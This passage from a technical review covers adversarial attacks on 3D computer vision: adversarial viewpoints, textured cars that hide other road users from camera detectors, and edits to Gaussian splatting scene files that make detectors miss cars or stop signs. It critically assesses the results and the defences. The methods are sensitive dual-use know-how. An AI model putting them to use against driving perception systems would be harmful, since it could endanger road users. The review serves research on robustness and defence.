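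The entropy term seems to help the attack carry over from the NeRF to the original model. Without it, the figures in the last row would be 87% and 77%.

ViewFool also tests its attack on eight real objects, each photographed with a phone, modeled with a NeRF, and then filmed from around the viewpoint the attack had found. ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the video frames for seven of the objects, labeling a school bus as a harmonica and a pineapple as a plate. It correctly classified every frame of the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from any side. The attack also worked on four objects photographed without a plain white background.

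These results are good for a physical test, although 100 frames from one short video are nearly identical. The test also lacks a comparison with videos from random angles, which would show how much of the success comes from the search.

Viewpoints that fool one classifier often fool others. Dong and colleagues built a benchmark, ImageNet-V, from 10,000 renderings that ViewFool found using ResNet-50, and tested 40 classifiers on it. Most scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. Adversarial training against pixel changes didn't help much, which makes sense because it doesn't include unusual angles.

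ViewFool does not include a defence. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) proposes training the classifier on adversarial viewpoints. It argues that ViewFool is too slow to use in this training, and that its single bell-shaped distribution covers only one cluster of the angles that fool the classifier, so a classifier trained against it overfits to that attack.

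### Building an object that hides others

*Adv3D* (Li, Lian and Chen, 2023) alters the object instead. It starts with a realistic NeRF of a car that has separate codes for shape and texture. The attack optimises only the texture, since a strangely shaped car would be hard to build. Unlike the rooftop objects made to fool LiDAR detectors, this car is meant to hide *other* road users without touching them, and it targets detectors that use only cameras.

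Each training step places the car at a random position and angle on the road, renders it, and pastes it into a recorded driving image. The gradient flows from the detector through the pasted pixels and the renderer to the texture code. The attack minimises the average of $-\log(1 - P)$, where $P$ is the detector's confidence in a box. A box with confidence 0.9 contributes 2.3 and one with confidence 0.3 contributes 0.36, so the most confident detections matter most. The attacker needs white-box access to the detector but no labels for the driving images.

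On driving scenes that the attack hadn't used in training, average precision fell by 43% to 62% across six detectors. Not all of this is due to the texture, because any car pasted into the picture covers things up. The detector may also correctly find the pasted car, which counts as an error because the labels don't include it. For one detector, BEVDet, Li, Lian and Chen measured this separately:

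| Pasted into the image | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.307 |
| Car with its normal texture | 0.234 |
| Car with an adversarial front, side or rear | 0.148 to 0.151 |
| Car with an adversarial texture all over | 0.132 |

The ordinary car accounts for about 40% of the total drop. The remaining drop is still large, and an attacker can cause most of it by changing only one part of the car. Li, Lian and Chen also report that the attack lowers average precision by more than 30% wherever they place the car. But an ordinary car lowers it by about 24% on average, so the texture may add little in the positions where the attack is weakest. The texture has less effect when the car is farther away and takes up less of the image.

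The textures transfer well to other detectors. Textures computed on four other models lowered BEVDet's score to between 0.140 and 0.148, almost as low as the texture computed on BEVDet itself did.

Li, Lian and Chen concede that people can easily spot the texture, and that the lighting on the rendered car doesn't match the scene. They refer to a real-world reproduction in a supplementary video, but the paper gives no success rate for it.

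They also tried to defend the detector by pasting one finished adversarial car into 30% of the training images, because computing a new one at every training step would take too long. Average precision against that car rose from 0.132 to 0.181, and the score on clean images rose slightly, from 0.248 to 0.255. Against a different car made in the same way, the defended detector scored only 0.130, so it had apparently learned to ignore just one texture. Even the gain against the first car is uncertain. The undefended scores under attack are identical to BEVDet's in the table above, but the clean scores are not, so the comparison may mix two models.

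### Editing the stored scene

Anyone who downloads a Gaussian splatting scene file can change it. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced two attacks, DAGGER and CLOAK. DAGGER uses the full chain of gradients to run projected gradient descent on the Gaussians, with a limit on the total change to their parameters. The attacker needs the scene file and white-box access to the victim model, but not the original photographs.

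DAGGER can in principle change position, size, rotation and opacity, but the experiments changed only colour. In 11 steps, it made Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, label a car as a person with more than 70% confidence. Other runs made the detector label the car as an elephant and a stop sign as a train. These are single examples, and Hull and colleagues give no success rate over many scenes. They did not test DAGGER on a second detector, or test any defence against either attack. MPAM-3DGS, an attack by another group, changes all the parameters, but according to Hull and colleagues it often leaves jagged edges.

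CLOAK relies on the fact that a Gaussian's colour can depend on the viewing direction $d$. The file stores coefficients $k_j$ for a set of fixed functions $Y_j$, called spherical harmonics, and the colour is

$$\mathbf{c}(d) = \sum_j k_j\, Y_j(d)$$

The first function is constant and the next three vary linearly with direction. With only these four, a Gaussian could have a brightness of $0.5 + 0.3z$, where $z$ runs from 0 for a view from the side to 1 for a view from directly above. It would look medium grey from the street and light grey from a drone overhead, and change gradually in between. Adding more functions lets the brightness change faster with direction.

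The CLOAK attacker controls the training images but needs no access to the detector. Hull and colleagues rendered a car from 210 angles. It looked normal in 110 views, had a road texture in 80 views from overhead, and showed a stop sign in 20 views from behind. In the scene trained on these images, YOLOv8 found the car in 80 of the 110 normal views and missed it in 78 of the 80 road views. Pasting false content into a single photograph had failed in the poisoning experiments because it was inconsistent with the other photographs, whereas most of the CLOAK views that show the roof are consistent with each other.

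But the comparison is between side views and overhead views, and YOLOv8 isn't good at recognising cars from above. In a later paper by the same group, its average precision on three ordinary cars seen from overhead was only 0.31 to 0.47. Some of the 78 misses would probably have happened anyway.

That later paper is *ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which needs neither the training images nor the detector. The attacker downloads a scene, renders about 25 views from the chosen directions, and asks an image-editing model to change them, for example to make a car look like grass. The attack then fine-tunes the scene to minimise

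$$a \sum_{v \in V_{\mathrm{adv}}} \ell\big(R(\theta, v), \tilde I_v\big) + b \sum_{v \in V_{\mathrm{ben}}} \ell\big(R(\theta, v), R(\theta_0, v)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the usual training loss, $\tilde I_v$ an edited picture and $\theta_0$ the original scene. The first sum makes the targeted views $V_{\mathrm{adv}}$ look like the edits, and the second keeps all other views as they were. Without the second sum, the false appearance spread into neighbouring views. The whole process took about 36 minutes on one powerful graphics processor.

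The success rates below count only views in which the detector had found the original object, which avoids the problem with CLOAK's test:

| Detector | Car as grass | Car as road | Stop sign as clock | Stop sign as football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 42.9% | 11.1% | 48.0% | 19.5% |
| YOLOv5 | 64.7% | 31.1% | 48.3% | 40.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 98.0% | 100% | 58.1% | 47.9% |
| YOLOv11 | 57.6% | 81.5% | 63.2% | 51.8% |
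| Faster R-CNN | 87.7% | 89.2% | 83.8% | 46.7% |
| DETR | 75.4% | 42.1% | 53.9% | 38.3% |

Hull and colleagues say that the road texture works less well than grass because the car's outline stays visible. The road texture did work less well against three of the six detectors, but the other three missed the road-coloured car more often than the grass-coloured one.

It's debatable whether these are adversarial examples. If a stop sign has been repainted as a clock and the detector labels it a clock, the label matches the picture. The false information is in the scene, so a more robust detector wouldn't solve the problem, and the attack doesn't need the detector's gradients.

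The role of the spherical harmonics is less clear than Hull and colleagues suggest. When they removed all the functions except the constant one, so that no Gaussian could change colour with direction, the grass attack worked about as well. They argue that the other functions are needed to hide the change from other angles, but for this test they report results only from the targeted views. Nobody on the ground can see a car's roof, so a false colour there might be hidden well enough even if it looked the same from every direction.

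Hull and colleagues tested ComplicitSplat against two defences, which they had to reprogram themselves because neither had public code. One is DefenseSplat, the wavelet filter designed to remove fine false texture. The other, DEGauss, alters a scene in advance to disrupt later editing. These are the average shares of views in which the six detectors found the object:

| Attack | Original scene | Attacked | With DefenseSplat | With DEGauss |
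|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car as grass | 52.8% | 24.8% | 13.2% | 0.1% |
| Car as road | 52.8% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 3.6% |
| Stop sign as clock | 82.5% | 26.3% | 32.7% | 42.6% |
| Stop sign as ball | 82.5% | 28.8% | 46.7% | 57.1% |
| Chair as floor | 82.4% | 10.5% | 12.8% | 13.6% |
| Horse as zebra | 64.4% | 34.6% | 32.6% | 42.9% |

The paper's main result is that the attack keeps 97.5% of its effect against DEGauss, but this figure averages two opposite results. DEGauss recovered about a quarter of the lost detections on the four attacks that don't involve a car, but made detection much worse on the car. Perhaps DEGauss itself damaged the car, but the comparison doesn't test this by applying DEGauss to a scene without an attack. DefenseSplat's weak results are less surprising, since a large patch of grass isn't just fine detail.

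Publishers could take the simpler precaution of signing their scene files, so that users can tell whether someone has changed them. Signatures wouldn't help if the publisher were the attacker. The paper considers only digital scenes, so it doesn't show that anyone could build a physical object that behaves this way.

### Classifiers that read the weights

Weight-space classifiers take the fitted parameters of a neural field as input, rather than a rendered image. A neural field, of which NeRF is one kind, is a network that stores one signal, such as a picture or a 3D shape, by returning its value at any coordinate. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (Shor, Fetaya and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who alter the original signal $x$ before the system fits a field to it and classifies that field. The paper's fields store small images and coarse 3D grids, not NeRF scenes.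 The fields for each dataset share most of their weights and differ only in a vector of 512 or 2,048 numbers.

The fitting step makes the attack harder, as it does in poisoning. If $\theta_k$ is this vector after $k$ fitting steps with step size $\eta$ and loss $\ell$, then

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_k, x), \qquad \frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{dx} = (1 - \eta H_k)\,\frac{d\theta_k}{dx} - \eta\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

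where $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\ell$ with respect to $\theta$, and 1 stands for the identity matrix. The attacker has to keep every step in memory and multiply by $(1 - \eta H_k)$ each time, so the gradient can fade away or blow up. For the 3D shapes, which take 500 fitting steps, this would need about 85 GB.

Shor and colleagues tried several shortcuts. One starts from the clean signal's fitted vector and follows only five more steps. BOTTOM runs all the steps but computes gradients in segments of five. A third solves for the gradient directly by assuming that fitting has converged, but it worked poorly because real fitting stops early. They also tried perturbing the fitted vector and then bringing the result back within the limit on the signal.

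The table shows accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), with each pixel allowed to change by 4 or 32 levels out of 256:

| Attack | MNIST, 4 | MNIST, 32 | Fashion-MNIST, 4 | Fashion-MNIST, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 97.6% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Full gradient | 94.9% | 80.3% | 79.1% | 48.0% |
| BOTTOM | 93.9% | 69.8% | 79.0% | 34.1% |
| AutoAttack | 96.8% | 44.0% | 80.8% | 5.0% |
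| BPDA | 9.5% | 7.6% | 16.7% | 15.9% |

Much of the classifier's apparent robustness to gradient attacks comes from gradient obfuscation. BOTTOM lowers accuracy more with a rough gradient than the attack that uses the full gradient, which should be the most informative. AutoAttack, which includes a query-only method, lowers it far more at 32 levels. BPDA, which here treats the fitting step as the identity when computing gradients, reduces accuracy to roughly chance for ten classes.

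But the BPDA result looks too good. Accuracy is already down to 9.5% at 4 levels and hardly changes when the budget grows eightfold. On Fashion-MNIST at 32 levels, BPDA does less damage than AutoAttack. It's also unclear how the identity could stand in for a step that turns the 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image into 512 numbers. The attack may be disrupting the fitting in some other way, and a test with random noise of the same size would help rule this out. AutoAttack's results alone show that the classifiers aren't robust to large changes, but the evidence on small changes depends on whether the BPDA result is right.

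Shor and colleagues suggest that fitting also removes some of the attack, because these networks learn smooth patterns first and may never reproduce fine noise. That would help, much as purification does, but an attacker could respond with smoother changes. Shor and colleagues also point out that an attack takes 100 times as long as ordinary classification, but this does little to stop attackers, since any 100-step attack has to run the model at least 100 times.

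The 3D results come from ModelNet10 shapes stored as grids of 15 × 15 × 15 cells, where the attacker can switch cells between full and empty. Accuracy fell from 73.4% to 66.0% with 10 changed cells and to 41.0% with 200, about 6% of the grid. The most effective attack at 200 cells perturbs the fitted vector, although it had almost no effect in the image experiments. Shor and colleagues didn't run the full-gradient attack or AutoAttack on the 3D shapes because of the computation required, and they report no BPDA results for them, so these classifiers could be much weaker than the figures suggest. They left out defences to measure the classifiers' own robustness, so these experiments don't show whether adversarial training would help.
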